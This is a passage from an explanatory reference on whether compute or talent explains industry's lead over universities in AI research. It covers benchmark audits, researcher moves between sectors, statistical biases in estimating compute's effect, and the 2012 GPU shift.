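| Collaborate with a company or join one | It has the compute and data | It may not allow publication |

Togelius and Yannakakis argue that academics' comparative advantage is high-risk exploration. Their main example is neural networks, which researchers kept working on despite theoretical reasons to expect failure. They want universities to reward failed attempts and stop making grants a condition of hiring and promotion. They also advise researchers to find a niche. Their own careers support this advice, since they helped to found research on generating game content automatically, which later proved useful for training agents. But both have tenure, and their success does not show how many other researchers chose an obscure topic that stayed obscure.

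Ignat and colleagues, a research group at the University of Michigan, listed 45 research directions in 14 areas. Each had to be rich enough for a doctoral thesis, affordable for a university, and possible without paying for a company's API. They excluded developing large language models. Their suggestions include translation for languages with little written text, sign language, and how children learn to speak from far less language than a model needs, and in most of these topics data is scarcer than compute.

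Both lists steer researchers away from the problems that large models handle best. But Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) argue in *First Tragedy, then Parse* that researchers who care about those problems can keep working on them. In 2005, Google used over a thousand processor cores to show that its translation system kept improving as it trained on more text, up to more than a trillion words. Academics feared that their work had become pointless. In 2013, however, a university group with modest hardware clearly won a public contest for translating into English, thanks to better software and cheaper computers.

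That recovery took eight years, longer than most doctorates. By then, well-funded groups had turned to other problems because each further gain required twice as much data. The compute used for leading models has since grown much faster than chips have improved, so waiting for cheaper hardware may not close the gap this time. BERT, once too demanding for many small laboratories, now runs on a laptop, but it is no longer close to the leading models.

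### Companies enter the niches

A group can lose its comparative advantage in one kind of research when technology changes. If AI agents allowed the company in the example to build 60 benchmarks a year instead of 10, it would give up only a third of an improvement for each benchmark, less than the half that the university gives up. The university's comparative advantage would then be in training methods, at which it is only a tenth as productive as the company. A group almost always has some comparative advantage, but it may not be worth much.

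In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4 percent). Models had also seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

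OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test from the training-data supplier Scale AI. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited the test with AI agents and had five engineers review each of 286 suspect tasks, for a total of 1,430 human reviews. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Few university groups could pay for that many reviews, although OpenAI also says that agents now make such faults much easier to find.

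Companies also have an advantage in data. Cognition and Cursor, which sell coding tools, can observe how programmers use them, while academics have to simulate users or build a product that attracts real ones. OpenAI also wants experts to write more benchmarks privately, so that the answers do not leak into training data. Such benchmarks could not be built from free public material, as Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench.

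John Yang, one of SWE-bench's creators and now a doctoral student at Stanford, has since released CodeClash, in which agents maintain their own programs over several rounds and compete against each other. Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* reports that every frontier model scored 0 percent on his next benchmark, ProgramBench, when it came out in 2026. Students can evidently still invent tests that the best models fail, though they may have to do so more often and leave the maintenance to organisations with more staff.

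Some of the topics that Ignat and colleagues recommended have also become crowded. In 2023 they listed complex reasoning, including the use of tools such as calculators and search engines, as a weakness of large models that academics could study. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview in 2024. A doctoral student who chose the topic in 2023 would have faced competition from frontier labs well before graduating.

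### Costs to the field

The arithmetic of comparative advantage treats all improvements as interchangeable. In the example, the university gives up one improvement and the company makes four more. If the university's improvement would have come from an approach no company was trying, the company's four may not replace it. Saphra and colleagues point out that neural translation, a different method, abruptly ended a decade of steady progress in the older statistical systems. If only companies work on training methods, the field could miss such a change.

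Low-compute work can also fail to influence larger systems. In the years after 2005, academics often used grammatical structure to improve translation systems trained on little data, which suited their budgets. Google tested the promising methods at full scale but never permanently adopted any of them in its statistical system, which was the leading one. Some of the work did help with languages for which little text existed.

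Academics also do not choose their topics entirely freely. Sam Work (2016), in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, interviewed 12 researchers in universities and companies. One academic complained that reviewers wanted to reject papers for lacking experiments on Atari games, which DeepMind had made popular. An industry researcher thought that academics should pursue big ideas with no obvious commercial use, but interviewees recognised that funding for these was hard to find. The sample is small and old, but it shows that a topic that needs little compute can still be a poor career choice.

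Besiroglu and colleagues add that companies can steer academic research by choosing which models to release. Outsiders then test and improve those models, which saves the company money. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend that public computing programmes prioritise work that companies are likely to neglect, such as interpretability, safety, and models for neglected diseases or languages with few speakers. Academics would then have a better option than limiting themselves to topics that need little compute or competing with companies on scale.

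### Access to the strongest models

Interpretability researchers outside a company can examine only models with public weights. Their findings may not hold for stronger models trained differently, and only the companies that own those models can check. Outside researchers can more easily audit models through an API. To test whether rivals' models had memorised SWE-bench answers, OpenAI had one of its own models question Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. The questioning model recovered exact details of the original fixes from both. A university could run a similar audit if it could afford the tokens.

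But OpenAI found its first clue in GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem. Outsiders normally see only a summary of that text. Companies also decide how long a model remains available. They have withdrawn the versions of Claude 2, GPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5 that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023, so nobody outside those companies can repeat those runs. Anyone can still run the two models that Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned.

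## Whether compute or people explain the industry lead

Companies have far more compute than universities, but they also employ a growing share of the researchers. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to confidential employment data from the US Census Bureau and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent by 2019. If the people who moved were unusually productive, industry would have gained on universities even without extra GPUs.

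### Who moves to companies

Departing professors get the most attention, but there are few of them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) counted 211 AI professors who fully or partly left their universities from 2004 to 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups.

Gofman and Jin also found that when departures of tenured professors were one standard deviation higher, about 5 percent fewer of the students who graduated four to six years later founded AI start-ups, and the start-ups they did found raised 20 percent less early funding. Start-ups in other areas of information technology showed no such decline. Professors who leave usually don't take university computers with them, so this is a rare case in which the people changed much more than the compute. It suggests that expertise matters apart from compute, although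 founding a company is not the same as doing research.

Most of the academic researchers who move to industry are younger. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 percent over the 2010s and early 2020s, and that about 70 percent of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years. According to *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions are the most likely to go. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move within a year as researchers ten years into theirs with average citations. That ratio compares two extreme groups, and the age difference between them accounts for part of it.

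New PhDs have also become less likely to work in academia. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched people who had published at 89 computer science conferences to their online career profiles to get the job histories of about 150,000 people. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 61 percent worked in academia three years later, and 26 percent were on the tenure track. For those who finished in 2020, the shares were 47 and 15 percent. Between the two cohorts, the share working at one of six large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5 to 11 percent.

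### The turn back towards academia

More recent figures seem to show the opposite. Stanford HAI reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22 percent from 2022 to 2024 and that all of the growth went to academia. It argues that this challenges the idea of a brain drain.

| Year of PhD | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
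| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Sixty-six of the 80 additional graduates went into academia. Industry's 65 percent share excludes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. With these graduates included, industry's share in 2024 was just under 63 percent.

The shift of new PhDs toward academia is weak evidence against a brain drain. Companies hired slightly more new PhDs in 2024 than in 2022, so academia gained mainly because there were more graduates to hire. The counts also do not separate permanent posts from postdoctoral ones, which last a few years and often lead to industry. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore measured jobs three years after the PhD. The figures also cover only new graduates, whereas the most cited researchers tend to leave academia some years later.

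Growth in compute did not bring companies proportionately more people. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about 11-fold over two years. Large cloud companies drove much of this growth. Companies' intake of new PhDs grew by 3 percent, although the number of openings may have limited hiring.

### What attracts researchers

When researchers give their own reasons, they cite pay most often. In CSET's 2022 survey, twice as many academics cited pay as computing resources, though compute may matter more now.

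The pay gap between industry and academia has grown. Akcigit and colleagues report that the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, both in 2015 dollars. In academia, the top 1 percent went from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers who left for industry eventually earned 63 percent more than similar researchers who moved between universities. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports that some new graduates were getting seven-figure offers by 2025.

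Gofman and Jin add that companies attract professors with computing resources, large datasets and the chance to put their work into widely used products. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, also consider data and compute a likely draw, but publication records don't show whether researchers moved for these or for higher salaries. Frontier labs now also attract researchers with early access to models, which no university can buy, however many GPUs it owns. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, point out that staff at these labs use models months ahead of those available to the public.

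The timing of academics' moves to industry offers some indirect evidence. Akcigit and colleagues defined incumbents as companies with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years in business. After 2017, the yearly rate at which academics under 40 left for incumbents rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the rate for other companies stayed at 2.6 percent. The transformer, which favors companies with a lot of data and compute, was introduced in 2017, so the pattern fits the idea that compute attracts people. But incumbents also paid the most, which could explain the moves too. Google, founded in 1998, reached 20 years in 2018, so its reclassification as an incumbent may account for part of the rise.

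### What happens to their work

Academics publish fewer papers after they join a company, although their output should rise if compute were the main thing they lacked. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who joined the six large companies with others who took tenure-track jobs. Five years after the move, those at the companies were publishing 57 percent fewer papers relative to the comparison group, and 46 percent fewer AI papers. Akcigit and colleagues compared people leaving academia with people changing universities, and found that after three years papers fell 64 percent and patents rose more than sixfold, from a low base.

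AI papers fall by 46 percent after a researcher moves to a company, more plausibly because companies publish less of what their staff discover and assign them other work than because compute harms research. If the move gives a researcher 100 times as much compute, attributing the whole fall to compute implies an elasticity of log 0.54 ÷ log 100, or −0.13. Part of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because researchers who joined the large companies had been publishing more and more in the years before the move, and a person hired after an exceptional year will usually have a more ordinary one next.

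Studies disagree about the quality of researchers' work after they join companies. Jurowetzki and colleagues matched movers with similar academics and found that the movers' citations rose at first, but the gain faded. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports lower novelty and impact after the move. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people at the six companies became less likely to produce any cited work but more likely to write an AI paper in the most cited tenth. Selective publishing by companies could produce this last pattern even if the research did not improve. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) interprets the early rise in citations as a sign that companies offer real advantages, but leaves open how much of their higher impact comes from hiring successful academics.

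### Talent as an omitted variable

Two groups with different compute usually have different people as well, and a simple comparison credits compute with both. The size of the error follows from a short formula. Suppose that output Y depends on compute C and on the talent of the researchers, T:

log Y = a + b·log C + g·log T

Here b is the true elasticity for compute and g the elasticity for talent. Someone who compares groups without measuring talent will find

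estimated effect = b + g × δ

where δ is the percentage by which talent rises, on average, from group to group when compute rises by one percent. The estimate is right only if talent has no effect on output (g = 0) or is unrelated to compute (δ = 0).

The invented company from the start of this reference had 100 times the compute of a university group and 5 times its output, which gives an apparent elasticity of 0.35. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who later joined the large companies had been publishing in the main AI fields at almost twice the rate of those who later took tenure-track jobs, which gives a rough idea of the talent gap. If the company's researchers are twice as talented and output is proportional to talent (g = 1), then talent accounts for δ = log 2 ÷ log 100 = 0.15 of the apparent elasticity, leaving 0.20.

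Publication rates are a crude measure of talent. Some researchers may have published more to get hired, or because their universities had more GPUs. A deeper problem, according to Boudou, who studies the productivity of scientists in universities and companies, is that people choose a sector partly because of preferences and expected gains that no dataset records. Most of them are only ever observed in one sector, so nobody knows how productive they would have been in the other.

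### Data, engineers and pay

Any other advantage likewise adds its own g × δ to the formula. The table continues the example. The talent gap comes from the publication rates above, and all the other values are assumptions.

| Input | Company's advantage | Elasticity | Effect on output | Part of the apparent 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 100 times | 0.1 | 1.58 times | 0.10 |
| Talent | 2 times | 1.0 | 2.00 times | 0.15 |
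| Private data | 10 times | 0.1 | 1.26 times | 0.05 |
| Engineers per researcher | 3 times | 0.2 | 1.25 times | 0.05 |
| All four | | | 5.0 times | 0.35 |

In this case compute explains less than a third of the apparent elasticity, although the company has 100 times as much compute. Many other assumptions would fit the two groups' totals equally well but give a different split.

Data quality can plausibly have a large effect on performance. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. If a company had better data, the resulting gains would look like an effect of compute. But small organisations can also curate data, as the Allen Institute did, so exclusive access to data may be less of an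 advantage than skill in preparing it.

Engineers matter partly because they help groups get more out of their compute. The academic training tests showed that good settings can more than double training speed on the same GPUs, a gain that would not show up in a count of chips. Engineers also build tools and fix failed runs, which would help even if the number of GPUs stayed the same.

Pay affects research output only indirectly, through who accepts the job and perhaps how hard they work, so a separate row for pay would count talent twice. Pay does help explain why talent and compute go together. A rich company can both buy chips and hire well-known researchers, so the two would be correlated even if no researcher cared about compute.

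### When success brings compute

Compute can also be a result of good research. A group with a celebrated paper finds it easier to win grants, raise investment or get its members hired by a company with more GPUs.

Miserocchi and colleagues measured the hiring effect at ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores, from 1 to 10, for both accepted and rejected papers. The conference accepted over 80 percent of papers averaging above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5, but decisions on papers in between depended heavily on the editor. The researchers took about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020. They left out those who already worked at the six large companies and gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled accepted ones in scores, age, education and past jobs.

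Acceptance raised an author's chance of working at one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points after two to three years. For students and postdocs, the gain reached 9.4 points. The matching was imperfect, since referees still scored the accepted papers 0.38 points higher on average. But much of the difference between the two groups was luck, and the lucky authors were more likely to end up with a company's compute. The effect on students and postdocs was mainly among men. Women whose papers were accepted were instead more likely to get tenure-track jobs, so early success does not lead everyone towards more compute.

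A pair of equations shows how large the resulting error can be:

log Y = b·log C + u

log C = d·log Y + v

The first gives the effect of compute on output and the second the effect of output on compute. The term u covers everything else that affects output, and v everything else that affects compute, such as a gift from a donor. If u and v are unrelated, a comparison of output with compute gives

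estimated effect = (b + d·r) ÷ (1 + d²·r)

where r is the variance of u divided by the variance of v. Let b be 0.1 and d be 0.5, so that a group with 10 percent more output attracts about 5 percent more compute. If u and v vary equally, r is 1 and the estimate is 0.48, almost five times the true value. Even if compute had no effect at all, the estimate would be 0.40.

The error shrinks when most differences in compute come from accidents unrelated to research. If v varies nine times as much as u, the estimate falls to 0.15. A researcher measuring the effect of compute should therefore look for groups that gained or lost it for reasons unrelated to their work.

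### Errors that hide the effect of compute

The biases so far make compute look more important than it is. Others do the reverse, and the most general of them comes from poor measurement. Figures for compute are often rough, and random errors in them shrink the estimated effect:

estimated effect = true effect × V ÷ (V + E)

where V is the variance of the logarithm of true compute and E the variance of the error. Random errors scatter the groups along the compute axis without changing their output, which flattens the line through the points. Economists call this attenuation.

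If groups' compute typically differs from the average by a factor of 10 and measurements of it are typically off by a factor of about 3, the standard deviations in base-10 logarithms are 1 and 0.5. The estimated effect of compute is then 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80 percent, of its true value. Among similar universities, whose compute typically differs from the average by a factor of 2, the variance of log compute falls to 0.09 and the estimate to 26 percent of the true value. An elasticity of 0.3 would look like 0.08. Comparing similar groups reduces the bias from talent and data, but it can make compute seem almost irrelevant.

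Statistical controls have the same side effect. If a study controls for talent, data and staff, the share of the effect that survives is

(L − R²) ÷ (1 − R²)

where L is the share without controls, here 0.8, and R² is the share of the variation in measured compute that the controls explain. With R² at 0.5, only 60 percent survives. The controls remove half of the variation in measured compute, all of it genuine, and leave the errors in place.

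Errors that are not random can make the estimated effect of compute too high or too low. If companies conceal more of their compute than universities do, the measured gap is too small and each GPU looks more productive than it is. In the example, recording the company's compute advantage as 30 times when it is 100 times would raise the apparent elasticity from 0.35 to 0.47.

Secrecy about results makes compute look less useful than it is. If the whole 46 percent fall in AI papers after a move to industry came from companies withholding results, the invented company would have published only 54 percent of its work. Its true output would then be 9.3 times the university group's instead of 5 times, and the apparent elasticity would be 0.48 instead of 0.35. These figures are upper limits, because some people at companies do less research.

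The problem appears on a larger scale in the Census data, where industry employed about 68 percent of AI researchers but produced only about 32 percent of AI papers. It therefore published a little over a fifth as many papers per researcher as academia did. Akcigit and colleagues classified people as AI researchers based on their papers and kept counting them after they stopped publishing, so the ratio reflects product work and career changes as well as secrecy. A count of missing papers would also not show whether companies' unpublished research is better than their published research, which it may be, since competitors would most like to copy the most valuable methods.

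### When controlling for talent hides part of the effect

Comparing researchers with similar records, as Liang and colleagues did for citations, helps account for selection. But if compute attracts talented people, an estimate that holds talent constant leaves out this benefit of compute.

The total effect of compute is then

total effect = b + g × k

where k is the percentage by which talent rises because compute rises by one percent. It differs from δ, which also includes talent that arrived for other reasons. In the example δ was 0.15. CSET's respondents named pay twice as often as compute, so suppose, very roughly, that compute was responsible for a third of the association. Then k is 0.05. With b at 0.1 and g at 1, the total effect is 0.15.

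| Method | Elasticity found | Output after 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore talent | 0.25 | 1.8 times |
| Hold talent constant | 0.10 | 1.3 times |
| Count only talent that compute attracts | 0.15 | 1.4 times |

(The table leaves out data and engineers to keep the arithmetic simple.)

A university deciding whether to build a cluster should use 0.15, because the new professors it attracts are part of the return. A government that funds every university should use something closer to 0.10, because most of the researchers one university attracts would otherwise have worked at another, which makes the gain to the country smaller. The exception is researchers who would have left the country or academia without the cluster.

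Estimates of compute's effect also depend on how talent is measured. A researcher's citations may partly reflect compute used in an earlier job. If so, controlling for citations removes some of compute's long-run effect, even when the new employer's GPUs did not help it recruit anyone. Work from before researchers' access to compute diverged would be a better measure, but many young researchers have hardly any.

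### Designs that could separate the causes

The cleanest designs change how much compute people have while leaving them where they are. The shift to GPUs after 2012 roughly did this for universities, and compute grants do it for individual researchers. A grant programme could compare applicants who barely won with those who barely lost, as was done at ICLR. A lottery among applicants whose proposals scored about the same would be even better, because it would make v in the equations above almost pure chance.

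Such a lottery would need many participants or large awards, because research output varies so much that small effects are hard to detect. Suppose the natural logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 1 and the true elasticity is 0.1. An 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level would then require roughly the following sample sizes.

| Increase in compute | Expected rise in output | Groups needed with the grant, and as many without |
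|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7% | 3,300 |
| 10 times | 26% | 300 |
| 100 times | 58% | 75 |

A programme that doubled every group's compute could run for years without a detectable effect on output, even if the compute helped. Measuring each group's output before the grant would reduce the number of groups needed to detect an effect, because much of the variation in output is between groups that are always productive and groups that seldom are.

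Moves between companies also provide evidence, since they usually change pay and secrecy less than a move out of academia does. If compute matters, researchers should become more productive when they join a company with more of it and less productive when they join one with less, but if only talent matters, their productivity should not change in either case. However, some researchers change labs because of compute, and their projects probably need it more than most. Moves forced by a closure or a merger would therefore be more informative, provided that someone could judge the unpublished work.

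To separate the effect of compute from that of engineering support, a funder could randomly assign similar research groups to receive GPUs, a full-time engineer, both, or neither. Experts would then judge all the results, including the failures, without knowing what each group had received. If GPUs helped little without an engineer but a lot with one, no single elasticity would describe the return to compute, and the gap between a company and a university could not be divided into separate shares for compute and people.

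## The 2012 shift to GPUs and the gap among universities

In the autumn of 2012, GPUs suddenly became far more valuable to AI researchers, for a reason unrelated to how productive any university was. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) therefore treated the change as a natural experiment. They found that large technology companies and the top 50 universities increased their presence at leading AI conferences, while the presence of universities ranked 201 to 500 declined. They attribute part of this split to unequal access to compute.

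### The ImageNet contest

The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, tested how well programs could recognise objects in photographs. AlexNet won in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. It used deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Researchers had discussed such networks for decades, but most considered them computationally impractical, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025). Three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on two GPUs made for video games.

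The contest's organisers called the result unexpected. Ahmed and Wahed argue that until then most researchers had used the same general-purpose processors and competed mainly on ideas. Afterwards, anyone with many GPUs had an advantage. Few people saw the change coming, so universities could hardly have chosen their staff or equipment to prepare for it.

### Comparing AI with the rest of computer science

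Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, covering general AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. The other 47 covered fields such as software engineering, cryptography and operating systems. They grouped universities by their place in the 2018 QS World University Rankings and separated the 46 technology companies on Fortune's list of the world's 500 largest firms. A paper counted for a group if at least one of its authors worked there, so a joint paper could count for several groups.

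The simplest way to estimate the effect of such an event is difference-in-differences, which compares the changes at two sets of conferences. In an invented example, lower-ranked universities publish 20 papers a year at the average AI conference before 2012 and 22 afterwards, while their average at other conferences rises from 20 to 30. The changes are 2 and 10, so the estimated effect is −8. These universities publish more AI papers than before, but 8 fewer per conference each year than they would have if their AI output had grown as much as their output in other fields.

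The method assumes that both sets of conferences would have changed equally without the event. Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm this from the years before 2012, so they used a more flexible method, generalised synthetic control. Leaving out random error, it takes the form

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + ηₜ + λᵢ·fₜ + β·xᵢₜ + θᵢₜ

where Yᵢₜ is the number of papers that one group of institutions published at conference i in year t. The term αᵢ is a constant for the conference, ηₜ is a shift common to all conferences that year, and xᵢₜ is the conference's total number of papers. The 47 other conferences reveal the hidden trends fₜ, and each AI conference's record before 2012 reveals how strongly it follows them, λᵢ. Together these terms forecast what would have happened without the event. The effect, θᵢₜ, is the gap between the forecast and the actual number.

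### Who gained and who lost

The table gives the average effect from 2012 to 2019, in papers per AI conference per year. An asterisk marks estimates that chance could explain.

| Group | Main estimate | Each paper divided among its authors | Using the 2011 QS ranking | Using the 2018 US News ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 | – | – |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 | +36.9 | +19.0 |
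| 51–100 | +4.2* | −6.1 | −6.1* | +6.4 |
| 101–200 | −0.1* | −6.2 | −5.1* | −7.1* |
| 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 | −13.9 | −14.9 |
| 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.4 | −4.2* |

Success in AI after 2012 could have raised a university's later rank, but using the 2011 ranking gives almost the same result. The loss for universities ranked 201 to 300 is also similar in every column, although one sentence in Ahmed and Wahed's text gives it as 8 papers instead of 14. The results for universities ranked 51 to 200 depend on the method.

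The loss per university is small. If all ten AI conferences met every year, a shortfall of 14.3 papers per conference would be about 1.4 papers a year for each of the 100 universities ranked 201 to 300. Each of the top 50 universities would gain about eight papers a year.

Much of the gain at the top came from joint work with companies. Joint papers by top-50 universities and companies rose by about 26 per conference, compared with 4 for universities ranked 301 to 500. Papers by companies alone rose by only 8. Ahmed and Wahed suggest that companies supplied compute and data while elite universities supplied trained scientists. If so, part of the gap among universities exists because companies preferred some of them as partners, and buying GPUs for the others would not necessarily close it.

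Many AI faculty also hold company posts to get access to company compute, data and models, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation. They often cannot publish the work they do there, but they learn what large-scale experiments can achieve.

### Evidence that compute was the cause

Ahmed and Wahed did not know how much compute any university or company had, so they looked for indirect signs of its role, such as timing. The effect for large technology companies was small at first, grew mainly after 2016, and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Training on large numbers of GPUs also became common only during these years.

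Ahmed and Wahed also used a list of terms such as "convolutional network" to identify deep learning papers at the ten AI conferences. The share with an author from a company rose sharply after 2012, while the shares of most other groups stayed fairly stable. This supports the view that companies moved into deep learning, but it is weaker evidence that a lack of GPUs pushed lower-ranked universities out, because their share should have fallen if it had.

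They also compared abstracts published between 2012 and 2018 at AAAI, a general AI conference. They scored each term by how often a group used it, giving less weight to terms that appear in most abstracts. Large technology companies scored highest on deep learning terms, and these companies and top-50 universities both mentioned GPUs more than universities ranked 301 to 500. The lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods, such as support vector machines, and about computational cost. A group short of GPUs would probably write this way, but so would one whose professors had trained in the older methods.

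Finally, Ahmed and Wahed related each group's papers to OpenAI's estimates of the compute behind the best-known models of each year. A rise of one standard deviation in compute was associated with 29 more papers per conference for companies and 4 more for top-50 universities. But they used the same compute figure for every institution in a given year, so the analysis cannot show whether the groups with more GPUs gained more. The 2019 figure also makes up about 85 percent of the total for all 20 years, so the result mostly shows that companies published a lot at the end of the period.

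### Skill, data and hiring

AlexNet's success was largely unrelated to universities' earlier choices, as a natural experiment requires, but it raised the value of more than compute. A university that wanted to do deep learning in 2013 needed GPUs, large sets of labelled data, and people who knew how to train the networks. Ahmed and Wahed stress that skill was unusually important in deep learning because nobody fully understood why it worked and much of the knowledge passed from person to person. Companies and rich universities could outbid others for the few experts.

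The early hardware requirements also make it unlikely that compute was a barrier at first, since almost any computer science department could afford two gaming GPUs. Compute could have become a barrier later, when competitive experiments needed dozens of GPUs, but by then the first groups to adopt deep learning had several years' more experience than other groups.

Bao and colleagues provide evidence on the role of skill. They followed 5,359 scientists who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. For each later year, they measured how closely a scientist's new papers resembled their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. After 2012, a 10-point increase in similarity was associated with a drop of about 1.8 percentile points in citation rank. Declining interest in the scientists' old topics explained only about a fifth of this drop.

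The penalty was close to zero until 2015 and then grew, much like the effect that Ahmed and Wahed found for companies. This timing is equally consistent with a slow change in the value of expertise and with growing use of compute. Bao and colleagues also found that scientists whose earlier work was close to deep learning later published slightly more, by about 0.16 papers a year. If such scientists were concentrated at top universities, those universities would have pulled ahead even if every university had the same GPUs.

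The loss of old expertise may have narrowed the gap. The scientists who had published most before were the slowest to change direction, which gave less established researchers an opportunity. If prolific scientists worked mainly at top universities, those universities gained despite this handicap, and compute, hiring and company partnerships would have to account for more of their gains. These are associations, since scientists chose how far to change direction. When Bao and colleagues matched similar scientists, the difference in citations was no longer statistically significant.

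### The comparison fields and trends before 2012

The comparison is valid only if deep learning did not affect the 47 other conferences. Several of them were in robotics, computer graphics and web search, where researchers also took up deep learning in the 2010s. If top universities gained there too, the comparison would understate the effect in AI. It could also overstate the gain in AI, because companies and universities may have moved researchers into AI from other fields, which would lower their numbers at the comparison conferences. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge this possibility for companies.

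Ahmed and Wahed checked their method by looking for an effect where none should exist. They found no significant effect when they moved the event to 2009 or when they treated software engineering as the affected field. Both published tests concern large technology companies. For universities, they show neither these tests nor how well the forecasts matched the actual numbers before 2012, so the evidence for a growing gap among universities is weaker than the evidence for the rise of companies.

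The choice of year is also debatable. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found that training compute stopped following Moore's law around 2010, before AlexNet, so some groups may have begun to benefit from GPUs before 2012. But researchers had written nearly all of the 2012 conference papers before the contest, so counting 2012 as an affected year slightly dilutes the average effect. Bao and colleagues start from 2013.

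The growth of AI conferences creates a more serious problem. The method adjusts for conference size, and its estimates imply that each additional 100 papers should include about 13 with an author from a university ranked 201 to 300. Suppose companies and top universities write all of the additional 100, while the lower-ranked universities publish as many as before. The estimated effect on the lower-ranked universities would then be about −13, almost the same as the −14 in the table. The estimate therefore shows that these universities missed out on growth, but not that their research output fell or that other groups displaced them.

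### Participation and quality

Ahmed and Wahed counted papers at selective conferences, which is some evidence of quality, but did not examine citations. Bao and colleagues found that scientists who moved furthest from their earlier work published fewer papers but received more citations per paper. A university that switched to deep learning could therefore appear to fall behind in Ahmed and Wahed's counts while its work became more influential.

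The ten AI conferences also do not include ICLR, which deep learning researchers founded in 2013. If companies and top universities sent many of their best papers there, the count understates their lead.

University rank is a rough stand-in for compute. QS ranks whole universities, not computer science departments, and New York University, home of the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, falls outside the top 50. *Cultural Differences and Perverse Incentives in Science Create a Bad Mix* (2025) also found that university ranking accounted for only a small part of the inequality in publications among scientists at KDD, one of the ten AI conferences.

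### Whether the gap has widened since

More recent studies use different groups and outcomes, so they don't directly extend Ahmed and Wahed's results. The clearest sign of a widening gap is in research spending. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a survey of 57 American computing departments that award doctorates. In the latest year, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while it hardly changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles. These sums cover all computing research, and only part of them pays for GPUs.

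Shared national computers could narrow the gap, but large research universities do most of the computing on them. Between 2014 and 2023, these universities had about 71 percent of the users and used about three-quarters of the computing time. By these figures, the average user at a large research university received only about 1.2 times as much time as a user elsewhere, so most of the imbalance came from differences in how many people used the machines. One reason, according to the National Science Foundation workshop report, is that many AI researchers do not know about these resources and smaller universities usually lack the experience and coaching needed to use them.

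In *Tracing Research Inequality in NLP*, Liang and Yu studied language research papers from 2010 to 2022, comparing the 10 percent of institutions estimated to have the most resources with the rest. Teams with fewer resources wrote relatively more about declining topics, such as machine translation and grammar. The difference was significant in 2016, 2018 and 2020 but did not clearly grow. When these teams cited richer teams, they also became less likely to use their methods. The share of such citations that involved using a method fell from about 33 to 26 percent over 12 years, by the fitted trend.

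But Liang and Yu predicted each institution's resources largely from its publication and citation counts. When they tested their model, it explained only 41 percent of the variation in research spending. Their "high-resource" label therefore partly reflects how much an institution publishes, and the high-resource group also includes companies.

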